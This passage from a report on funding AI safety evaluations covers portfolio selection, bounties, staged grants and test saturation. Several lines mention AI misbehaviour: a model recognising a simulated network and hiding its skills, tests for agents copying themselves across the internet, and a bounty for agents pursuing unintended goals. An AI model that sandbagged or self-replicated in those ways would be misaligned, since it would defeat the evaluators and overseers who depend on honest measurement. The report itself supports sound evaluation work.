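| Cyber | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cyber | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Biological | 0.5 | 5.0 | **5.0** | |
| Oversight | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | **3.2** |
| Multi-agent | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

This set is worth 6.0 + 5.0 + 3.2 = 14.2. The oversight test gets a grant although reviewers ranked it fifth.

A second cyber test can still be a better choice than the oversight test if cyberattacks matter enough. It adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 times the cyber weight, which exceeds the oversight test's 3.2 once the weight passes 16. The third cyber test adds only 0.1 times the weight, so it would replace the biological test only if the weight passed 50. The three best-scoring proposals are therefore the best set only if cyberattacks matter more than five times as much as biological weapons.

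Some tests usually exist before a funder chooses new ones. If a published test already has a 0.6 chance of revealing dangerous cyber skills, the best cyber proposal adds 2.4 instead of 6.0 and drops from first choice to third. A funder can find the existing tests in a coverage table, but it needs to replace the table's ticks with estimates of each test's chance of revealing the danger.

The formula also adds up a test's value across all the threats it addresses. Once the funder has chosen the first cyber test and the biological test, a project with a 0.3 chance on each of cyberattacks and oversight would add 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. It would beat the specialised oversight test, even though it is worse at testing oversight.

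Multiplying the tests' chances of a miss is correct only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system recognises any simulated network and hides its skills. The first two cyber tests could still have a 60% and a 50% chance of finding the danger when used alone, but together they would find it 67% of the time instead of 80%. The second test would then add 0.7 instead of 2.0. A second test of the same threat is worth much more if it uses a different method.

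### What financial diversification gets right

The idea of judging investments together goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 that the risk of a collection of shares depends on how they move in relation to one another. If an investor splits money equally among *n* shares, each with variance *σ*² and each pair with correlation *ρ*, the variance of the return is

*σ*² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

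Splitting an investment equally among ten uncorrelated shares reduces its variance to a tenth of that of a single share. If the shares have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding more shares can't bring it below half. Similarly, adding more tests that share a weakness does little to reduce the chance that all of them miss a problem.

Spreading tests across different threats raises the expected value of the whole set, because two tests that find the same danger reveal only one danger between them. Investing is different, because the gains from two shares add up even when both rise together. Spreading money across equally promising shares therefore makes returns steadier without raising the expected return.

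Low variance can even be a bad goal. A test with a 95% chance of revealing a danger of weight 1 has an expected value of 0.95 and a variance of about 0.05, while the oversight test has an expected value of 3.2 and a variance of about 15. A sufficiently risk-averse investor would choose the first, but a funder who chose this way would end up paying for tests of minor dangers with predictable results.

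### How close the one-at-a-time method comes to the best set

Computer scientists call the method in the table greedy, because it takes the largest gain available at each step. It found the best set in the example, but it can miss it in other cases. Suppose a funder can afford two tests, and two threats each have weight 10. A broad test has a 0.5 chance of revealing each threat, and two specialised tests each have a 0.9 chance of revealing a different one. The greedy method takes the broad test first, because it is worth 10 and the others are worth 9 each. It then takes a specialised test, which adds 4.5 and brings the total to 14.5. The two specialised tests together are worth 18.

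Such losses are limited, because the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value when grants cost the same and the measure of value has two properties. Adding a project must never reduce the value of a set, and a project must never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. The coverage formula has both properties. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) sets out the standard proof.

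Suppose the funder can make *k* grants. At any point, the gap in value between the current set and the best set is no larger than the sum of what each of the best set's *k* projects would add to the current set. So at least one of those projects would close at least 1/*k* of the gap, and the greedy method picks a project that adds at least as much. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the best set's value, and this fraction is always below 1/*e*. The greedy method therefore guarantees at least 70% of the best set's value with three grants, and at least 64% with 20.

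These are worst cases. Dutta and colleagues also give a better guarantee for proposals that overlap less, which reaches 100% when they don't overlap at all. A funder with a handful of proposals can compare every set. But the last stage of the UK AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants chose 20 projects from 82, and there are about six billion billion ways to do that. Optimisation software might still find the best set, but a panel can follow the greedy method and argue about each step.

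### Grants of different sizes

Ranking evaluation projects by marginal value per dollar is a natural way to account for their widely varying costs, but it can fail badly when used alone. Suppose a funder has $5 million and can choose between a $200,000 project worth 0.8 and a $5 million project worth 15. The small project offers more value per dollar (4 per million against 3), so the funder chooses it first. The remaining $4.8 million can't cover the large project, and the funder ends up with a value of 0.8 instead of 15.

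Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, analyse the usual repair:

1. Repeatedly choose the project with the highest marginal value per dollar.
2. If a project doesn't fit the remaining budget, skip it and consider the next one.
3. Compare the finished set with the most valuable single project the budget allows, and fund whichever is worth more.

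This method provably guarantees 42.9% of the best possible value, and no higher guarantee is possible for it. A funder that works down a ranked list and stops at the first project that doesn't fit the budget is guaranteed only 35.8%. The guarantee is much better when every grant is small. If none costs more than 5% of the budget, choosing by value per dollar achieves at least 61%.

*Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2014) describes a slower method that restores the full 63%. The funder starts with every affordable set of three projects, fills out each set by adding the projects that offer the most value per dollar, and keeps the best result. With 82 proposals there are at most 88,560 starting sets, which a computer can easily handle.

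Ranking tests by value per dollar also favors cheap ones, and a quiz will always cost less than a simulated office. This does no harm if the funder honestly estimates how little a quiz would reveal. But if the funder gives every plausible test a chance of about 0.5, quizzes will rank highest.

### Reserved budgets

Few funders will want to estimate the chance of success for every proposal. They can get much of the benefit by setting aside money for each threat category and choosing the best proposals within it. In the example, making one grant in each of the three highest-weighted categories gives the same set as the greedy method.

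Without a rule like this, funders tend to give more money to topics that already get attention. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, sorted more than 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and matched them with over $203 billion of project funding. Their measure of a topic's visibility and momentum explained over a third of the variation in funding between topics. Prominent topics also received far more money per researcher. Some of these topics probably deserved it, and funding also produces papers that make a topic prominent, so the result doesn't show that the funding was misplaced.

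The European Innovation Council (2025), which funds early-stage technology for the European Union, expected to divide €120 million roughly equally among four subjects. The number of proposals varied a lot:

| Subject | Proposals | Equal share | Share in proportion to proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots for construction sites | 93 | €30 million | €17 million |
| Crops and plant-based manufacturing | 108 | €30 million | €19 million |
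| AI agents for cancer care | 219 | €30 million | €39 million |
| Fuels and chemicals from waste | 247 | €30 million | €44 million |

The last column shows roughly how the money would be divided if each area's funding were proportional to its number of proposals, as it is on average in an open lottery with equal-sized grants. Equal shares gave robotics applicants more than two and a half times as much money per proposal as applicants working on waste. This helps if robotics matters as much as waste, but the money is poorly spent if the robotics proposals are weak.

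A reserve works only if the money is tied to the subject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, including many to AI safety groups. In 2024 it created special tracks, with their own grant evaluators, for two values it calls fairness and freedom, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). For 2025 it planned to spend $2–4 million on each. But its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations of $13.99 million from evaluators on the freedom track and $1.8 million from those on the fairness track.

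The freedom evaluators spent some of that money on applications that were not about freedom. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the evaluators combined, and those aimed at both values received $10.71 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially. In effect, the tracks had reserved influence for people with particular interests, who could support whatever they liked. For 2026 the fund added themed rounds, each considering only applications submitted to its theme, which is much closer to a reserved budget.

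A funder can also cap the number of projects per category, which prevents crowding but doesn't ensure that every category gets something. Dutta and colleagues report that caps lower the greedy method's guarantee to half the value of the best set the caps allow. For most funders, it seems better to reserve a modest minimum for each important category and open the rest of the budget to all than to use strict caps or equal shares. If a category has no good enough proposals, its money can go to another category or towards commissioning a test.

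### Panels that judge the whole set

The European Innovation Council (EIC) also selects projects in two steps. Reviewers first assess each proposal separately, and an evaluation committee then considers what each would contribute to a consistent portfolio. The EIC tells applicants that it will sort proposals into categories to balance the set. Sassen's *EIC Programme Managers* describes how programme managers, who specialise in particular sectors, guide the committee's choice.

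The second step is about cooperation as well as avoiding overlap. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *EIC Portfolio Approach*, the chosen projects should exchange information and work towards common goals. Teams building AI evaluations could do the same by sharing a simulated company network, which would make each test cheaper. But all the tests would then share any flaw in the simulation.

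The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more mathematical procedure. Each evaluator specifies how much an extra dollar would be worth to each applicant as its grant grows. An algorithm then uses these values to allocate money for each evaluator in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2025, evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants through this process, including $548,000 for METR and $754,000 for SecureBio.

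The procedure handles diminishing returns within one organisation well, because an evaluator can say that a group's first $200,000 is vital and its next $500,000 much less so. But if each function depends only on the size of that applicant's grant, it can't account for two applicants planning the same test. Evaluators have to notice the overlap and adjust their functions in discussion, which the process allows. A funder of evaluations could make this routine by showing evaluators an updated coverage table after each round of allocations.

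### Programme directors who can depart from the scores

Funders could instead put one well-informed person in charge. The best evidence on this comes from *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), which studies ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology. ARPA-E hires technical experts as directors for three years to design programmes and choose projects. Outside experts review every full proposal, but the directors don't have to follow the scores.

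Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme, they compared the proposals the agency's directors chose with the same number of proposals ranked highest by average score. Of 165 finished projects, 55% would not have been funded under the ranking. Still, an extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about and those they called creative.

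Interviews with nine current and former staff suggest that wanting variety was one reason directors departed from outside reviewers' assessments. A programme on electric-vehicle batteries, for example, funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that didn't use lithium. Directors could compare similar proposals and back several approaches. Outside reviewers couldn't easily do this because half of them read six proposals or fewer.

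The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on early results. After adjustment for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award, they were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication and 2.6 points more likely to produce a patent application. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For patent applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Projects with one especially low review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was one of only two significant results among 15 comparisons and may be due to chance.

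The study has no outcome data for the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, so it doesn't show whether the directors chose better than the ranking would have. It also measured each project separately. A varied set might be better because one approach succeeds where the others fail, and average publication or patent rates wouldn't show that benefit.

Evidence from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute also suggests that departing from scores may do little harm. Wang recounts that extra public money let the institute fund 165 grants that would otherwise have missed its funding cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. The two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per million dollars.

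However, Wang's finding that average scores beat one reviewer's enthusiasm is a reason to be wary of adding a formula that rewards disagreement. ARPA-E's directors also favoured proposals with a champion, but they had discretion, studied all the proposals, and could read the champion's reasons and the applicant's reply.

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney think the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies where the existing innovation system works badly. AI safety evaluation fits that description fairly well. The main danger is that, because the field is small, a director may know many of the applicants or favour the same threat they do. A director who passes over a higher-scoring proposal should therefore write down which threat the chosen project addresses, which tests already exist and what the funder gives up by choosing it.

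### Lotteries within categories and money for unlisted threats

A funder that wants to use a lottery can hold a separate draw within each category. In the example, it could draw one of the three cyber proposals and fund the biological and oversight tests directly. The coverage formula gives these averages:

| How the funder chooses three projects | Average coverage value |
|---|---|
| Three best scores | 9.0 |
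| Draw three from all six proposals | 11.5 |
| Draw one cyber test, then fund the biological and oversight tests | 13.5 |
| Largest marginal value each time | 14.2 |

The open draw beats the ranking here only because the three highest-scoring proposals all address the same threat. Drawing among the cyber proposals yields 0.7 less than choosing the best of them, but only if the funder can tell a chance of 0.6 from one of 0.5. If it can't, the draw loses little and treats the three teams equally.

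The Swiss rule described by Heyard and colleagues would work well here, with a separate funding line for each category. Categories with one or two proposals don't need a draw, and the funder should decide whether each proposal is good enough.

Neither reserved budgets nor the formula helps with threats the funder has left off its list. A test of an unlisted threat has a coverage value of zero, so even the tenth cyber test would score higher. The simplest remedy is to set aside a share of the budget, perhaps 10–15%, for proposals that make a specific case for a new threat or that search for unforeseen behaviour, though no study shows what the right share is. Reviewers should judge these proposals against one another, and the funder should add any convincing threat to its list before the next round.

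### Who sets the weights

The weights a funder assigns to different threats are as disputed as reviewers' scores. Experts disagree about whether AI systems are more likely to cause a disaster through biological weapons or through loss of human control, and calculation can't settle that. But a funder that ranks proposals by score also weights the threats implicitly, because the reviewers' private opinions and the number of proposals on each threat determine how the money is divided among threats.

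Disagreement about weights also matters less than it seems, because many different weights lead to the same choices. Here are the best sets in the example under four weightings:

| Cyber | Biological | Oversight | Multi-agent | Best three projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | First cyber, biological, oversight |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 4 | First cyber, biological, oversight |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 | First cyber, biological, second cyber |
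| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | First cyber, biological, multi-agent |

The first cyber test and the biological test are selected every time, so the funder can approve them and use its meeting to discuss the third grant. That grant should go to the oversight test if oversight has more than half the weight of cyberattacks and more than 1.25 times the weight of multi-agent harm. People who cannot agree on exact weights may well agree on those two comparisons.

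To set the weights, a funder could ask about ten people with different expertise, none of them applicants, to divide 100 points among the threats privately, before anyone has seen the proposals. The funder would then find the best set of projects under each person's weights and count how many of these sets include each project. Publishing the weights would help applicants, provided the call for proposals also explained that a second test of the same threat will usually count for less. Otherwise everyone may apply to test the threat with the highest weight.

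The funder can handle the remaining disagreement by averaging the weights or by giving each view its own part of the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does both. Its evaluators allocate money separately, and an artificial extra evaluator, which averages all their functions, recommended another $3.58 million in 2025. Separate budgets protect minority views. For example, SecureBio's whole $754,000 came from the main track. But separate budgets also let one person's mistake become a grant, so every project should pass a common quality check first.

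### Weak proposals, small grants and useful overlap

Choosing a set could also lead a funder to buy a bad test just to fill a gap. In the example, the oversight test stays in the set only if its chance of revealing the danger is above 0.25, because below that it adds less than the 2.0 available from a second cyber test. The method therefore rejects weak proposals if the estimates are honest. But people who badly want a gap filled may overestimate a test's chance of revealing a danger, so the estimate should come from somebody who doesn't know how large a gap the test would fill.

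The formula also leaves out the harm a misleading test can do, since it never gives a test a negative value. The greedy method's guarantee assumes that adding a project never makes a set worse, and a misleading test breaks that assumption. A funder should therefore set a minimum standard for construct validity before calculating coverage values, and leave a gap unfilled if no proposal meets that standard.

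Spreading the money over more threats could also make each grant too small, but evidence on research funding in general gives some support for smaller grants. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) found that concentrating money on elite researchers brought diminishing returns, and suggests that smaller grants to more people may produce more publications and citations. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites evidence that small grants help productivity more than large grants to research centres do.

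This evidence applies poorly to evaluations, because half the money for a series of laboratory studies may produce half the papers, but a simulated hospital that is only half built may test nothing. Suppose a full grant has a 0.6 chance of revealing a danger of weight 10, for a value of 6.0. Splitting the same money between that danger and one of weight 8 gives a value of 7.2 if each half-grant has a 0.4 chance of revealing its danger, but only 3.6 if each has a 0.2 chance. Funders can find out which case applies by asking each team what it would deliver with half the budget.

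Some overlap is useful as replication. The formula counts what a second cyber test catches that the first one misses, but not its value as a check on the first one's results. In the example, the oversight test beats the second cyber test by 1.2, so the funder should prefer the second cyber test if it values that check at more than 1.2. A close repetition of an existing test may also be cheap. If it costs a quarter of a grant and is worth 1.0, it provides 4.0 per full grant, which is more than the oversight test provides.

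Replication also breaks the rule of diminishing returns, because a repeat is worth nothing until somebody has funded the original. The greedy method may overlook both if the original seems to have little value on its own. Dutta and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee that covers such cases but falls towards zero as projects depend more on one another. The funder can instead treat the original and its repeat as a single proposal with a combined cost.

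### When several funders see the same gap

If two funders use the same coverage table, both may fund tests for the same gap. In the example, the first oversight test adds 3.2, but a similar one paid for by another funder adds only 1.9, slightly less than the neglected multi-agent test. Funders may also make the opposite mistake, each leaving a threat alone because it expects somebody else to pay.

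A funder that is unsure of other funders' plans can include that uncertainty in its estimate. If there is a 50% chance that another funder will pay for a similar oversight test, this one is worth 3.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 2.6 on average, which is still more than any other remaining project would add. A rumour that somebody else is working on the same threat is therefore a weak reason to drop a project, though a signed grant may be a good reason.

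The easiest way for funders to coordinate is to tell one another which tests they are about to fund, which threats those tests cover, and when they expect results. They could go further and take turns choosing from a shared list of proposals, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators do with a single budget. If the funders agreed on the weights and the grants were the same size, this would be the greedy method with several funders paying. It is probably better if they don't agree on the weights, because a shared mistake about what matters would leave the same gap in everyone's funding.

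Funders can also show one another which good projects they couldn't afford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) published recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn was providing, to connect organisations with other donors. More than a quarter of the money recommended in 2025 was pledged to match outside donations, partly to diversify the sources of funding. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation. Matching pledges could backfire for tests of threats that few donors care about, because the teams working on them may be unable to raise the outside money.

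AI companies complicate coordination because they may not want to reveal which dangers they are testing for. They could still tell a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute, which dangers in a shared table they have already tested for. Other funders would then know whether an independent test for a given danger would be the first or a check on a company's own test.

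## Commissioning, staging and retiring evaluations

A funder can reserve money for a neglected threat and still receive no proposal worth funding. It then has to persuade a team to work on the threat, or specify a test itself and pay someone to build it. Either way, it has to consider how long the test will stay useful, because AI systems now beat some tests within weeks of the tests being finished.

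### Five ways to fill a gap

| Route | Who specifies the test | Who loses if it fails | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow call | The funder names the threat, and applicants design the test | Mostly the funder, which pays in advance | Capable teams exist but haven't considered the threat |
| Tender | The funder, in detail | The supplier if it delivers late or badly, the funder if the specification is wrong | The funder knows exactly what it wants |
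| Bounty | The funder sets a standard, and participants choose the tasks | Mostly the participants | Small, separate tasks that are easy to check |
| Planning grant | The team, while the grant runs | The funder, but only a small sum | No existing team has all the skills |
| Building in-house | The funder's own staff | The funder | The material is secret or hazardous, or the test is urgent |

A narrow call for proposals is the smallest departure from an open one. Anthropic's call for wellbeing evaluations named the subject and some features of a good test, and left the design to applicants. A narrow call works if suitable teams have overlooked a threat, but it won't help much if nobody has the skills to test for it.

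In a tender, the funder writes the specification and suppliers compete to meet it. In 2025, the EU AI Office issued a tender worth about €9 million, with separate lots for risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Separate lots reserve money for each risk, so many good bids on cyberattacks don't reduce the money available for the others.

Public buyers usually have to consider price. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a contract for research and evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that gave quality 70 points, price 20 and social value 10. If the cheapest bid gets all 20 price points and the others get points in proportion, a bid at twice the lowest price loses 10 points and needs at least 10 more on quality to make up for it. That seems a reasonable balance if the assessors can recognise a valid test, but otherwise a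 cheap quiz may beat a realistic simulation. AISI awarded this contract without advertising it first, which saves time but may exclude good teams that the buyer doesn't know.

A tender also leaves the funder with the most important risk, that a supplier delivers exactly what the contract describes, on time, but the test doesn't measure the danger. The funder can reduce this risk by making the last payment depend on checks of the finished test, such as whether human experts can complete the tasks and whether a second team gets similar results.

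### What happened with bounties

METR paid a bounty of $300 for each hour that an accepted task would take a professional. Its first call asked for tasks of more than two hours, and ideally some of more than 20, so a typical payment would have been between $600 and several thousand dollars. METR paid out over $100,000, and at the standard rate $100,000 buys about 330 hours' worth of tasks, or about 17 tasks of 20 hours each.

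In November 2024, METR moved from buying finished tasks to commissioning them. It stopped accepting submissions to its bounty, invited people to suggest ideas, and offered to hire them to develop tasks under contract. *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for stopping submissions.

AISI opened a bounty the same month for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. AISI supplied its own written standard and a template, and a member of its technical staff reviewed each design. Applicants whose designs passed got feedback as they built the test and £2,000 for computing costs. They received the full bounty, typically £3,000 to £15,000, only if the finished work met the criteria. Interest was higher than AISI had expected, and AISI extended the deadline for designs by two weeks.

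METR paid by task length, which encourages people to look for tasks that take an expert a long time but are quick to set up. AISI based its payments on development time, at £100–200 an hour, and on quality. That is fairer to someone who builds an elaborate environment, but gives less reason to make the task hard for an AI agent. Since difficulty determines how long a test stays useful, METR's rule seems better for a funder that can check the estimates of task length.

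Participants carry a lot of the risk under both rules. Someone who spends 100 hours on a £15,000 task, with a 50% chance of acceptance, would earn an average of £75 an hour. A salaried researcher might accept that risk for a weekend project, but a non-profit with wages to pay probably couldn't. AISI reduced the risk by approving designs first and by trying to tell people early how likely they were to be paid.

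Bounties can also create a lot of reviewing work. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine winners, who shared $3,750. Reviewing every submission by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken about 150 hours. Palisade had an agent run the submissions and a language model search the logs for real misbehaviour before people chose the winners. It wanted striking examples, not a balanced set of tests, so a bounty with a stricter specification might attract fewer unsuitable entries.

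### Building it in-house, and paying people to change topic

AISI builds many of its own tests. Its staff have tested more than 30 advanced models and made a benchmark for early signs of self-replication. Building tests in-house avoids sending hazardous details to outsiders, and the people who build a test learn directly from using it. But the same organisation designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, so it should pay somebody outside to look for mistakes. Most foundations have no engineers and would have to hire a team before they could begin.

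Persuading outside researchers to change topic is expensive. Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond when an agency offers money for a particular subject. It took a substantial amount of funding to move a scientist even a small distance from their usual work. But more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

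The barrier may be lower in AI evaluation, because a team that can build a simulated company network can reuse much of its software for a simulated hospital. It is probably just as high when the team lacks clinical or biological skills. In either case, a bounty of a few thousand pounds will mostly attract people who could already build the test.

A planning grant lets a funder find out whether an evaluation can be built before paying for all of it. Suppose a funder wants to know whether an AI agent could mislead the doctors who supervise it. It might give a security engineer, a clinician and a measurement specialist $50,000 for three months to agree on a threat model and build two sample tasks. If they decide that nobody can build a valid test yet, the funder has lost $50,000 instead of $1 million and has learned why no such test exists. A planning grant also lets several people start together,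 which helps when none of them could make progress alone. AISI offered a very cheap version of this in its bounty by introducing applicants who were interested in similar ideas.

### Ten pilots or four full grants

A planning grant can be the first stage of a larger one. In staged funding, a funder makes many small grants, checks the results against criteria it set in advance, and then expands some projects and ends the rest.

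Suppose a pilot costs $100,000 and a full grant costs $1 million, whether or not a pilot came first. For $4 million, a funder can make four full grants, or fund ten pilots and expand three of them into full grants. Assume that 30% of the projects could produce a valid test and that reviewers can't tell which.

The four full grants produce 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 valid tests on average. The result of the staged approach depends on how much the pilots reveal:

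| What the pilots reveal | Valid tests from four full grants | Valid tests from ten pilots and up to three expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which projects will work | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| A fair amount | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.9 |

In the middle row, a project that would work has an 80% chance of passing the check, and one that wouldn't has a 30% chance. About 53% of the projects that pass would work. The staged approach also produces fewer faulty tests, 1.3 on average instead of 2.8.

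Staging produces more valid tests than four full grants if more than 40% of the projects the funder expands are good, since three expansions then yield more than 1.2 valid tests on average. With these numbers, good projects have to be about 1.6 times as likely as bad ones to pass the check. Staging is a poor choice for routine work, because if more than about three-quarters of the projects would succeed anyway, four full grants produce more valid tests than three expansions, even when the pilots are perfectly informative.

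A useful check has to test the part of the project most likely to fail. For an evaluation, a funder could ask for five sample tasks and require that:

- experts in the subject can complete them and consider them realistic
- two people grading the same attempt usually agree
- the best available model fails most of them, after a serious effort to help it succeed

The last condition matters because if current models already do well on a pilot, the full test will probably soon be too easy to be useful. Funders should make exceptions when a model's success would itself be important news.

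Staging saves nothing if the funder never stops a project. At ARPA-E, the American energy agency, directors can depart from reviewers' scores when choosing projects. They can also change a project's milestones, budget and length while it is running, or end it early. In 2020, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's records to study this practice as a way for a public funder to manage risk. A private foundation could do the same, but the person who chose a project may be reluctant to admit that it has failed. It would be sensible for the funder to have somebody else judge the pilots, and to explain in the call for proposals that most projects will end after the pilot. Teams could then plan for this, and it would do less harm to their reputation.

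### A test that took five months to build

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy's network had strong defences and no planted way in.

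Two models beat the Zero Energy cyber test the first time AISI used it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "a lot longer".

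The test was still worth the money. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt, so the test showed a clear change between generations. It also gave AISI evidence to support OpenAI's decision to put both newer models in its highest category of cyber risk. Saturation can be the most important result of a realistic test, but the pass rate can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous.

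Teams can extend the life of a test by recording time and cost, which can still distinguish models when other measurements no longer do. This requires very little extra work. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy may also remain useful for models from other companies, which AISI expects to test.

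METR has had a similar problem with the tasks it uses to measure how long a piece of work AI agents can complete. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a 95% upper bound of 60 hours. Because the collection had so few tasks the model couldn't do, METR could show that the model was at least fairly capable but not where its ability ended.

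### What a short life does to the value of a grant

Suppose a test is worth *b* a month until it saturates. Models improve while the team is still waiting for money and building, so the clock starts when the funder receives the proposal. If saturation is equally likely in every month and takes *T* months on average, the chance that the test is still unsaturated after *t* months is *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. A test that is ready after *D* months then has an expected value of

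*b* ∫<sub>*D*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup> d*t* = *bTe*<sup>−*D*/*T*</sup>.

The table gives this value in months of useful life. The second column allows five months for building, as with Zero Energy. The third adds a ten-month wait for a funding decision, roughly as long as applicants to the AI Safety Fund's call on agents waited.

| Average time to saturation | Ready after 5 months | Ready after 15 months |
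|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| 12 months | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Halving the time to saturation from 24 months to 12 reduces a test's value by 60%, because building it takes up a larger share of the time before it saturates. A slow decision also matters more for tests that saturate quickly. The ten-month wait removes a third of the value when saturation takes 24 months, and more than four-fifths when it takes six.

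To compare projects, a funder should estimate how much value each proposed test would add per month to the tests it has already chosen, then multiply by the number of months it expects the test to be used. A modest test that lasts two years may be worth more than an excellent one that lasts three months. The exception is a test like Zero Energy, where most of the value comes from finding out that models have crossed a threshold. The funder should value that result separately and ask whether the test will be ready before models cross the threshold.

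Pilots are also less useful when tests don't last long. If the pilot stage adds three months and tests last 12 months on average, the value of each test falls by 22%. The 1.5 valid tests in the example are then worth as much as 1.2 delivered without the delay, the same value as the four full grants provide. Funders should keep pilots short and let successful teams continue working during the check.

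Saturation won't be equally likely in every month, and nobody can predict it accurately for a single test. The best general evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 text benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as highly saturated when the five best models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The increase with age was not statistically significant.

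Two findings from a study of 60 benchmarks bear on what a funder should ask for. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, while keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference. The second result is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private, so it isn't a good reason to stop keeping questions private.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how they measure saturation. Their measure divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected error, and assumes that more questions mean less error. If those scores are 90% and 86%, a benchmark with 100 questions gets a saturation index of 0.93 out of 1, and one with 10,000 questions gets 0.47. The extra questions help to separate models with close scores, but they won't keep the test useful once models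 can answer all of them. A funder that cares about dangerous capabilities should therefore usually pay for harder tasks before paying for more tasks.

### Paying for upkeep

Evaluations can also break when the software they depend on changes. Arcadia Impact described this problem in a 2025 funding appeal for Inspect Evals, a free collection of more than 90 evaluations that it maintains and that AISI, its American counterpart and METR all use. Some evaluations stop working entirely. Worse, others keep running but give different results without anyone noticing.

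Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, and received enough for 1.2. It raised another $50,000 from individual grantmakers, two of whom said a larger funder should be paying. With that money, it expected to have about £90,000 for three months, or £1,000 per evaluation. The maintainers estimated this need themselves, and the figure includes adding new evaluations, but even £4,000 a year per evaluation is far less than most tests cost to build.

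Maintenance is most valuable for the tests that are hardest for models. Suppose a finished test would take 12 months on average to saturate and, without maintenance, would break after 12 months on average. If the two are independent, its expected useful life is 1/(1/12 + 1/12) = 6 months, and maintenance doubles that to 12. If the test would instead saturate in three months, maintenance extends its life only from 2.4 months to three.

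Adding harder tasks costs much more than other kinds of upkeep. METR's experience shows that even doubling the number of long tasks may not delay saturation by much. A team that already has the simulated network, the grading software and the right specialists can probably produce a harder version faster than a new team could. A funder could set aside perhaps a fifth of each grant for harder tasks and release it only if the test is in use and close to saturation.

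Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire a benchmark. A grant agreement could require the team to publish a notice once the test can no longer distinguish between the best models, and to state what the test can still be used for. A retired test might serve as a quick check on smaller models. Funders would also know from the notice to update their coverage tables.

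### Finding out whether the choices were good

The most direct sign of success is that somebody used the test in a real decision. Coefficient Giving cites LAB-Bench, which tests skills needed for biology research, and Cybench as examples from its 2023 call. Only months after the call closed, the British and American government institutes used both in their pre-release testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

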